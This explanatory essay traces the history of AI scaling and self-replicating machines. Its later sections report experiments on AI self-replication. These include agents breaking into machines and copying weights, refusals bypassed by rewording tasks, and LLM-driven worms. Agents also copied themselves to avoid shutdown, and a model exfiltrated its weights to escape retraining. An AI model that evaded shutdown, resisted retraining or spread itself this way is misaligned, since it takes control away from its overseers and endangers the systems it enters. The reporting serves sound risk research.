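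The 2022 formula predicts a slowly shrinking error in guessing text. People often claim more for scaling laws. Amodei, for example, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". This may be a fair description of what has happened to models' abilities, but it is a separate observation and doesn't follow from the formula.

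The same arithmetic helps show whether speed is necessary. A personal computer in 2000 ran at about a billion clock ticks per second. At one useful operation per tick, it would have taken nearly 19 million years to train Chinchilla. One of the machines Joy forecast for 2030, a million times as fast, would still have needed almost 19 years. So nobody could have built such a model by this method in 2000, even with full instructions. Another method might need far less computing, since children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that Chinchilla needed.

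### Chips, money and better algorithms

AI developers got their twenty doublings much sooner than Joy expected, mostly by spending money. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about twenty doublings in ten years. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, accounts for five of them. The other fifteen had to come from buying more chips, running them for longer and designing chips for neural networks. The comparison with Joy is loose, since he was describing a single machine and these are whole training runs that may use many thousands of chips. Still, it shows that he overlooked the effect of larger budgets by considering only improvements in chips. Kurzweil's law did allow for people spending more on a technology as it paid off.

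Developers also learned to do more with each operation. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every fifteen months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to more than fourteen doublings of computing power.

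Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each invention contributed to the improvement. They took a small model, replaced one component at a time with an older design, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components saved less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older kind of model, but the components together delivered 7.9-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, and Ho's figure is nearly 300 times that.

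Much of the gap closes if some inventions save more computing at larger scales. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest loss (a measure of prediction error), but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If that trend continues up to the scale of training in 2023, the transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold. Hoffmann's finding that developers had been training their models on too little text contributes another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these reduce the computing needed about 3,360-fold. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, the same improvements would reduce it about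 20-fold, less than the gain from ten years of Moore's law.

These numbers rest on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights and Chinchilla had 70 billion. A 6.5-fold gap from Ho's estimate also remains. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on the quality of training data, which may be a large omission. They cite a September 2026 podcast titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Their study also stops in 2023, before developers began to rely on models that reason at length before answering. They cite an estimate that such reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run.

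If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, nobody can cleanly divide the credit between computing power and algorithms, because the gain from each depends on the other. The transformer was of little use without big computing budgets, and those budgets would have achieved much less without it.

Their result is also the best evidence that speed helps people find methods. A researcher who invented the transformer in 2000 could have tested it only at a tiny scale, where it has little advantage over its rivals, and might well have dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms could do worse than today's at small scale but better at large scale, and that nobody will notice this until someone runs a large test. A limit on computing power would therefore slow the search for better algorithms too.

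Models that reason before answering are another exception, like chess programs. A faster chip lets such a model do more reasoning before a deadline, which usually improves its answers, so the model becomes somewhat more intelligent without any change to the program.

### What the machines can do

Dertouzos said in his exchange with Kurzweil that intelligence centres on the ability to reason, even imperfectly, using common sense. By 2026 it is hard to deny that machines meet the reasoning part of that description. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to 李 (2026) in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, a Chinese report on the model's release. Later that month henry (2026)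 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had previously solved.

Progress elsewhere has been fast but uneven. Astra led Epoch's overall index of ability with 166 points, but Lee notes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks on a test of operating a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed 65.7 per cent and took nearly twice as long per task.

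Common sense, the other half of Dertouzos's test, is harder to judge from scores like these. A computer can check the answers to many problems in mathematics and programming, and a system could get very good at them while understanding little about everyday life. Operating a computer for someone probably takes more common sense, and Astra still scored well below perfect on that task.

### When AI does the research

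Kurzweil's law depends on people using each generation of tools to build the next, and in AI research the tools have begun to do some of the building. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed attempt so far to measure the effect, estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, examining Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing and staffing and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's help.

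The estimate is loose. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the case for acceleration depends on the unreleased models. He says that a sceptic looking only at the public models could reasonably see a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. He also reports that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

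METR may have given AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. This research computing is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the labour and computing stays the same, the pace rises by about 46 per cent. If the company also doubles its computing, the pace doubles. In that case the extra labour explains less than half of the speed-up, and Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is also below half.

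The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If a company bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying, it's reasonable to credit AI with the gains from the chips as well as those from its own labour. But the practical difference is large. If Tadepalli is right, a regulator could slow the feedback considerably by limiting the computing that companies use for experiments. Such a limit would achieve less if AI's labour drives most of the feedback by itself.

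METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. A rise may also become harder to detect. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### What is left of Dertouzos's objection

Dertouzos was right that speed alone is not enough. If OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the newest chips, it would get the same answers sooner. His objection also applies to anyone who predicts the date of machine intelligence from chip speeds, as Joy did. But he used it to support a stronger conclusion, that nobody could yet see in current research the technologies that would make computers intelligent, so there was nothing yet to worry about. That was reasonable only as long as faster chips changed nothing else. Cheap computing made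 it worthwhile to try learning methods at scales nobody had been able to afford. The results attracted money that paid for more chips, and some of those chips now run models that help to look for better methods.

An algorithm can look unremarkable for years and then become very valuable when someone runs it on a large enough machine. Someone applying Dertouzos's rule, to stop when danger is imminent, would therefore get little warning from watching chips and algorithms separately.

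## Whether physical machines could copy themselves out of control

Even an intelligent chip can't make another chip. To copy itself, a machine has to gather materials, turn them into parts and put the parts together. Joy's fear of robots and nanomachines depends on their doing all of this without people.

### Von Neumann's design

The mathematician John von Neumann showed that nothing in logic rules this out. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951), he imagined a machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of simple part float around in large numbers. The machine consists of:

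- A constructor, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
- A copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it, as a photocopier duplicates a recipe.
- A controller, which has the constructor build a new machine, has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate inside the new machine and turns it loose.
- A description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

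The description of the machine leaves itself out, because otherwise it would also need a description of that description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use the description twice. The machine follows it to build a new constructor, copier and controller, then copies it and puts the copy inside the offspring. Without that copy, the offspring could not reproduce.

Von Neumann compared the description to a gene two years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. Cells do follow their DNA to build proteins, and they copy it when they divide. Von Neumann also saw how such machines could evolve. A random change to the instructions for the copying machinery would usually be fatal. But the description could also include an extra device that plays no part in copying, and a change to that part of the description would alter the device without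 stopping the machine from reproducing. This is the logic behind the "evolved copies" that Joy expected intelligent robots to make.

But von Neumann supplied his machine with ready-made parts, and making the parts is most of the work of making a real machine.

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980 a NASA study tried to design a factory that could copy itself from raw soil. The attraction was economic. The year before, a working group had estimated that, starting with 100 tons of machinery on the Moon, an ordinary factory would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while one that multiplied itself first would take less than 20 (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). The study's leaders had meant to avoid such a controversial subject, but NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, insisted on it, and four participants formed their own team to work on it.

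In the team's design (Freitas and Zachary, 1981), a 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon and unpacks itself. Some robots melt soil into slabs of basalt for a floor, while others strip-mine the ground around it. The factory extracts useful elements from the soil, casts and machines them into parts, and assembles the parts under a roof of solar cells. The team assumed that the seed could make 100 tons of its own components a year.

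After a year of setup, simple doubling would give 512 factories by the end of the tenth year, with a combined output of about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary expected about a million tons because they assumed that many factories would work together to build each new one and that its machines would start work before it was complete.

All this growth depends on *closure*, which means that the factory can make every part of itself. Making a missing part requires another machine, which has parts of its own. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), from the study's final report, explains when this process ends. Suppose a design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of 0.5 new kinds. The list grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and levels off at 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the list levels off at 10,000. If the average is 1 or more, the list never stops growing.

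Earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves had estimated that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible. The rest would have to come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Closing the last few per cent also takes much more raw material. To obtain every element it needed, the lunar factory would have had to process 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of itself, even though the team had kept its design to 18 elements. With the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry, it was 2,984 kilograms. Reaching 90 per cent took only 2 to 14 kilograms. *Lunar Demandite* (2022) adds that the Moon is short of copper, sodium and halogens. The factory would have processed its soil with hydrofluoric acid, which contains the halogen fluorine.

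The team concluded that machines could in principle make everything they needed to copy themselves, but that importing some parts might be more practical. Importing parts would also be safer, because people could stop the growth by halting the rocket deliveries. If 4 per cent of each copy's mass came from Earth, a thousand copies would need 4,000 tons of deliveries. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the project.

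### Grey goo

Eric Drexler proposed avoiding the parts problem by building with atoms and molecules, which already exist in nature. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described *assemblers*, molecular machines that would build things by guiding chemical reactions. An assembler that could feed on natural materials would need no mines or chip plants. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind might spread like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. People in the field called this the *grey goo* problem. Joy quoted the warning at length and thought a breakthrough in assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

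Drexler showed how fast self-replicating machines could multiply by imagining a single machine in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every 1,000 seconds. Each copy does the same, so the population doubles 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 69 billion.

Those 69 billion machines could be very hard to notice. If each had about 70 million atoms, a later estimate for a minimal assembler, together they would weigh about a tenth of a milligram. After another 73 doublings, or about twenty hours, they would weigh roughly as much as all the carbon in living things, though Drexler knew that the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before that.

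### What stops the doubling

Forecasts that extend a doubling indefinitely have a poor record. Brown and Duguid give the example of Thomas Malthus, whose arithmetic implied that the human population would be 256 times larger by 2000, but it grew only about sixfold. People chose to have smaller families, however, and grey goo couldn't choose to replicate less, so the limits on its growth would have to come from physics and chemistry.

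Robert Freitas, one of the four on the NASA team, calculated some of these limits in the month Joy's essay appeared, when he was working for the nanotechnology company Zyvex. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) assumed a machine that could eat any living thing and copy itself in 100 seconds, about ten times as fast as the fastest bacteria. If nothing slowed them, its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about two hours.

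Self-replicating machines would first have to reach the material they consume. Wind blowing at 10 metres per second would take about a month to spread them around the world from one place. An attacker who released them in a million places could cut this to 40 minutes, so distance protects people much less from an attack than from an accident.

The machines would also run short of materials. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of living matter by weight, enough for machines built largely of diamond-like carbon. Sulphur is much scarcer, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although engineers might design machines that need less.

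Energy would run short at about the same time as carbon. Burning all living matter would release about 10^23 joules. Freitas thought building a kilogram of machine would probably take about 100 million joules, so turning all the carbon in living things into machines would take about 1.2 × 10^23 joules.

Copying errors could slow the machines even more. Suppose a machine of 70 million atoms is ruined if one atom is out of place. If the builder misplaces one atom in a billion, about 93 per cent of the copies work. If it misplaces one in ten million, fewer than one copy in a thousand works, and the population takes about 760 rounds of copying, instead of one, to double. A good design would tolerate some mistakes, but heat makes them more common. Freitas's example is a tiny force sensor that is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time near room temperature and 3 per cent at 227°C.

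### Heat as a limit and a warning

Freitas considered waste heat a tighter limit than distance or materials. If the machines worked too fast, they would burn their food or boil the water in it. They would need about 20 months to consume all life if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which he thought was near the limit of what climate scientists could detect immediately. Faster machines would produce more heat and be easier to detect. Much slower ones might not outpace regrowth, since that would require removing between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year.

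The 20-month estimate is too long even by Freitas's own numbers. His formula assumes that consuming the last half of the living world would release about 5 × 10^23 joules, but he says elsewhere that burning all of it would release only about 10^23 joules. Half of it would therefore release a tenth of what he assumed, which reduces the formula's result to about two months.

In the mailing-list post *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Hal calculated that the warming would become noticeable only after the machines had converted about a millionth of all living matter. Six or seven more doublings, at 100 seconds each, would heat the Earth to 100°C, leaving 10 to 12 minutes to respond. The heat would then slow the machines, but it would already have killed everything. Peter McCluskey questioned the heat limit itself, because Freitas assumes that the machines must release all their heat in a way that slows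 them down.

A temperature alarm would therefore be little use against the fastest machines. Freitas also recommended constant ecological surveillance, which might find the machines before they produced much heat. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* concludes that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy, so people would need to prepare them in advance.

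The calculations are more reassuring about accidents. Freitas thought a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would be so hard to design that it was very unlikely to arise by accident. In the near term, he worried more about simpler machines that ate one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads. These would be much easier to design, and traffic would spread them. They could do enormous damage, but people would survive it.

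### Machines outside the laboratory

Brown and Duguid argued that self-replicating machines would depend on their surroundings. They quoted Ralph Merkle, who had worked with Drexler on computer simulations of nanomachines, as writing that artificial replicators "function in carefully controlled artificial environments". This was true of the few that existed. The simple mechanical replicators from the late 1950s that Freitas and Zachary mention, for example, worked only in highly specialised surroundings.

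Invasive species seem to contradict the argument. Kudzu, an Asian vine, has smothered large areas of the American South without anyone preparing the ground for it. Brown and Duguid themselves discuss an Australasian seaweed that escaped from aquariums and spread across the sea floor off France and California. Some scientists suspected that ultraviolet light in the aquariums had changed its genes. If so, a plant altered in a controlled environment thrived outside it.

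But the seaweed's ancestors had spent hundreds of millions of years adapting to changes in temperature, food and light, and a machine would start with none of those adaptations. Merkle thought it was hard to design a machine that could copy itself even in a controlled environment, and harder still to design one as adaptable as a living thing. His argument is convincing for the first artificial replicators and for laboratory accidents. It is weaker if someone deliberately builds a hardier machine, and it hardly applies to engineered organisms, which inherit their adaptability. For this reason, some biologists worry about mirror-image bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from reversed versions of life's molecules.

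Brown and Duguid also cited a poll of experts at a robotics conference at MIT in 2000. Asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, the experts collectively gave it a zero. That shows how little the field shared Joy's fear, but the rating gives no reasons for the experts' confidence, which is harder to justify because the question had no time limit.

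### Factories that stay put

In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody needs free-living replicators to make useful things with nanotechnology, which is a better reason not to expect grey goo. They proposed *nanofactories*, in which specialised molecular machines stay fixed in place and pass parts along, as on an assembly line. A nanofactory could make another nanofactory when its owner wanted one, so production could still grow exponentially. But it would run on prepared chemicals and outside power, and it could not move around, feed on natural materials or evolve.

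A nanofactory would depend on its supplies just as a car depends on petrol and can't run on tree sap. To turn one into grey goo, an engineer would have to add abilities that its owner had no use for. This greatly weakens Drexler's 1986 fear of a simple laboratory accident. Phoenix and Drexler still thought that someone could, with great difficulty, build a dangerous replicator on purpose, and they wanted governments to prohibit it. They were more concerned that countries would use nanofactories to mass-produce ordinary weapons, which would be easier to make and more useful to an army.

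Joy could reply that his first worry was always malicious individuals, who he claimed would need only knowledge. But to make grey goo, they would first need a molecular manufacturing industry to learn from, and then years of work on a machine with no commercial purpose.

### Robots that build robots

The twenty years Joy gave for the arrival of an assembler ended in 2020 without one, though chemists have made much simpler molecular machines. In 2023 Feng Zhou and colleagues at New York University reported tiny DNA robots that could build copies of themselves. The researchers supplied the DNA pieces and controlled the process with heat and ultraviolet light. The robots were therefore much more like von Neumann's machine, which drew its parts from a reservoir, than like anything that could survive in the wild.

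Larger robots have been helping to build robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots and only 100 people would supervise. By the early 2000s, robots at a Fanuc plant could work for weeks without supervision. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory designed to make up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year, and said its own robots would help build them.

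These factories are still far from closure. The NASA team planned to approach it in stages. Robot arms would first assemble more arms and a computer from large ready-made units, then from smaller components such as chips, motors and gears, and finally build the machines that make the components. Today's robot factories do much of the assembly, with people's help, but they buy many of their components from other companies. Hobbyists face the same limit with the RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer's group at the University of Bath developed in the 2000s. It can print many of its own plastic parts, but its owner has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the copy.

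Chips remain the hardest parts for a self-copying machine to make for itself. The most advanced ones depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Automated carriers move silicon wafers around a modern chip plant, and people seldom touch them. But people still build the plant and install and repair its equipment, and other factories provide the chemicals and spare parts. No robot factory or chip factory can make its products entirely on its own, let alone build another factory.

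Better AI could help with some of this. The NASA team distinguished closure in matter and energy from closure in information, which means that the system can direct all its own work. AI is improving fastest at directing work, and robots with better control software could take over more of the assembly and repair. Self-replicating machines would still need ore, refineries and chip plants. An AI program can copy itself without any of these if it can access computers that people have already built.

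## Whether AI programs can copy themselves and spread

In his exchange with Dertouzos, Kurzweil used computer viruses to show that self-replication takes little intelligence. He also wrote that a technology can be dangerous without human-level intelligence. Dertouzos replied at length but never answered the point about viruses.

Kurzweil was right about computer viruses, and von Neumann's design helps explain why they copy themselves much more easily than robots could. A robot that copies itself needs a constructor, a copier and a supply of parts. A computer already does the work of the constructor and the copier for any program it runs, so a virus only has to supply a description of itself.

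Computer viruses copy themselves easily, but they are limited evidence of whether a capable AI model could do the same. A virus can be smaller than a photograph and run on almost any computer. A capable model's weights can fill more than a hundred gigabytes, and the model needs powerful chips to run at a useful speed. Only experiments can show how hard it is for such a model to copy itself.

### From nuisance to damage

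Self-replicating software was causing serious harm before anyone had a capable model to copy. Joy thought it was a nuisance that at worst took down a machine or a network, but taking down a network became much more serious once hospitals and businesses could no longer work without one. A *worm* is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself, and it does not need to be intelligent to do damage. In 2017 a worm called WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Another, NotPetya, caused more than $10 billion in damage (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026).

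Intelligence would make a worm harder to stop. An ordinary worm can use only a fixed list of software flaws, so it stops spreading when people fix them. A fix for the flaw that both 2017 worms used had been available for months before they spread. Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack on each machine, so fixing a single flaw would not stop it. The worm read published warnings about three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, and exploited them.

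WannaCry could only encrypt files once it had spread, but copies of a capable AI model could write software, deceive people or look for new security flaws.

### Four things people call self-replication

Headlines about AI replicating itself can refer to any of these:

- Copying: an AI program makes a working copy of itself on a machine it already controls.
- Gaining machines: it gets into computers that nobody gave it access to.
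- Persisting: its copies keep running, either because something pays for the computing or because nobody removes them.
- Choosing: it does any of this without an instruction to replicate.

Researchers have shown many times that AI programs can copy themselves. They have also shown AI programs taking over other machines in laboratories, where the machines were easy to break into. Nobody has shown an AI program keeping its copies running for long outside the laboratory. The known cases of AI programs choosing to copy themselves come from staged tests.

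### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems could copy themselves, a line that many safety statements said AI should never cross. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with just over 70 billion weights. The researchers connected each model to a command line and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

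Some failures were quite basic. In three trials the Llama agent could not work out how to replicate itself. For example, its plan left out the model that a copy needs to run, or it started a dummy server and treated that as the model. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model because of a suspected conflict between two programs, which ended its run.

The researchers also asked the agents to tell their copies to make further copies, and both models managed this at least once. In a separate test, they added code that ordered an agent to replicate when it received a shutdown signal. The agent did so, and its copy survived. Because the researchers had written the order, the test is not evidence that the agent wanted to survive.

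In their next study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran ten trials on each of 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

OpenAI and Google had tested their own models on related skills and reported little risk. The Fudan team used slightly better *scaffolding*, the software that connects a model to its tools, which made the model plan three steps ahead. This may explain some of the difference in results. But the Fudan agents also had access to the target machine and all the files they needed, so the task was much like installing complicated software from a folder. An agent needs this skill to spread, but with this skill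 alone it cannot spread beyond the machines it has been given.

### Palisade's break-ins

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers told AI agents to break into another machine, copy a model onto it along with the software the model needs, and start the model. The agents had to find the weakness in each machine themselves. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

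| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals | Weights copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | Qwen3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | Qwen3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | Qwen3.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | Qwen3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | Qwen3.5 |
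| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | its own |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | its own |

In nine months, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 per cent (2 runs in 36) to 81 per cent. The trend is striking, but the test conditions were very favourable. Each target machine had one easy flaw and no other defences, login details stored where an intruder could find them, and chips powerful enough to run the model. The models were also told which machine to attack.

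The 81 per cent is also not quite a rate of self-replication, because the agent ran on Opus 4.6 but installed Qwen3.5. Anthropic keeps Opus 4.6's weights on its own servers, where the agent can't reach them. Any further attack would have come from Qwen3.5, which is much less capable. It succeeded in 19 per cent of its runs against the first target, 9 per cent against the second and 6 per cent against the third. With one attempt at each, it would get through all three about one time in a thousand.

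The smaller and newer Qwen3.6 did complete a chain of three copies. The researchers gave it a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different security flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

Qwen3.5 took full control of the first target in 64 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. Its agents often failed to find the model's files or to finish moving them. Kurzweil was right that replication does not require intelligence, but copying a large model was harder than breaking into a badly defended computer.

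The refusals offer little protection. Air and colleagues found that they could often get around them by describing the task differently, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse. They also report that AI companies have become less strict about self-replication. Anthropic's safety policy once required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, but the 2026 version no longer includes that ability among its thresholds for stronger safeguards. OpenAI no longer delays releasing a model because it can self-replicate.

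### What the sceptics say

Security experts were less impressed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that the agents had carried out "fairly standard" intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". The researchers had told the agents to replicate, given them tools and directed them to machines with many security flaws. The experts doubted that anyone could move the huge model files around a monitored company network without raising suspicion. Watkins said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate because it needs too much computing power. He was more worried about criminals using AI to speed up ordinary attacks.

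Air and colleagues concede much of this. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that an agent can reach, break into and run a model on, and they didn't test whether agents could find them. But they argue that the obstacles are shrinking. Qwen3.6 is small enough to run on a good consumer graphics card, and it did as well as GPT-5.4. They also point out that companies working on AI routinely move enormous files, so a copy might not stand out on the machines best suited to running it.

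In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic further weakened the objection about hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

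The tests were simplified and left out some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). A small model that can pass them is far less capable than Mythos. Watkins may therefore be right that the most dangerous models can't spread this way, while weaker ones can.

His point about criminals is correct but not very comforting, because a worm that a criminal releases can copy itself just as well as one that escapes.

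### Paying for copies or stealing the computing

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the AI Security Institute (AISI), has 20 kinds of task covering what a model would need to do to replicate across the internet: obtain its own weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep access to them. On 15 of the 20, the best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of its attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten.

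Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at using fake identities to pass the checks that banks and other financial services require. They also struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights and to set up copies that would keep running. Some models identified the test environment as a simulation and refused to continue, so the scores may understate their abilities.

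AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later described rapid progress. On 11 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were still weakest at installing themselves on new machines and staying there, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. High scores on separate tasks can also overstate a model's ability to complete the whole process. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time at each of four consecutive stages will complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

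The cost of renting chips limits how many copies can support themselves. The chip that Qwen3.6 needs rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. To keep running, a thousand copies would have to earn between $9 million and $18 million a year without a bank account.

Copies on stolen machines avoid this cost, but they last only until someone notices them. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the worm ran on stolen computing power for seven days at a time, inside a closed network. It did not try to hide, since the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped it do so.

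### Copying without an instruction

In most of these experiments, people told the model to replicate. In one exception from 2025, Pan and colleagues gave an agent an unrelated task and let it discover that people intended to shut it down. In some trials, the agent copied itself to another device so it could keep working.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents on realistic jobs. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate when under pressure with access to a cluster, a group of machines set up to run many copies of a program. Starting another copy is a normal way to handle too much work on a cluster, so an agent that starts too many may be showing bad judgement rather than trying to escape.

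Whether a model tries to copy itself depends heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, it copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own tests, even as models became far better at it.

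That could change as companies train agents to pursue longer assignments. An agent can't finish a job if someone shuts it down, so a spare copy could help it achieve almost any goal. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into new machines just to complete an assignment. Tests may also give agents more access than their designers intend. Anthropic has found four incidents in which Claude had real internet access during tests of its hacking ability.

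### When copies multiply

Whether copies spread or die out depends on how many of each one's successors, on average, survive long enough to make copies of their own. Epidemiologists use the same idea for diseases such as the flu, which Joy took as his model of self-replication.

Suppose there are 100 copies and each makes an average of 0.8 lasting successors. The next generation has 80, the one after that 64, and the population dies out after about 500 copies in all. If the average is 1.2, the next two generations have 120 and 144 copies, and the twentieth has more than 3,800.

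A high success rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to spread. A program that copies itself successfully in 81 per cent of attempts will still die out if people remove each copy after one attempt. If each copy gets ten attempts, a success rate of only 19 per cent is enough for the number of copies to grow, because each copy will average 1.9 successors.

A copy could have time to spread before anyone detects it. Air and colleagues cite a figure of ten days for how long companies typically take to detect an intruder. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Qwen3.6 needed about 50 minutes each time it successfully copied itself to another machine. At that pace a copy could make 288 attempts in ten days, and even a 1% success rate would produce nearly three new copies. But it would need to find 288 suitable machines to attack, a step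 Palisade did not test.

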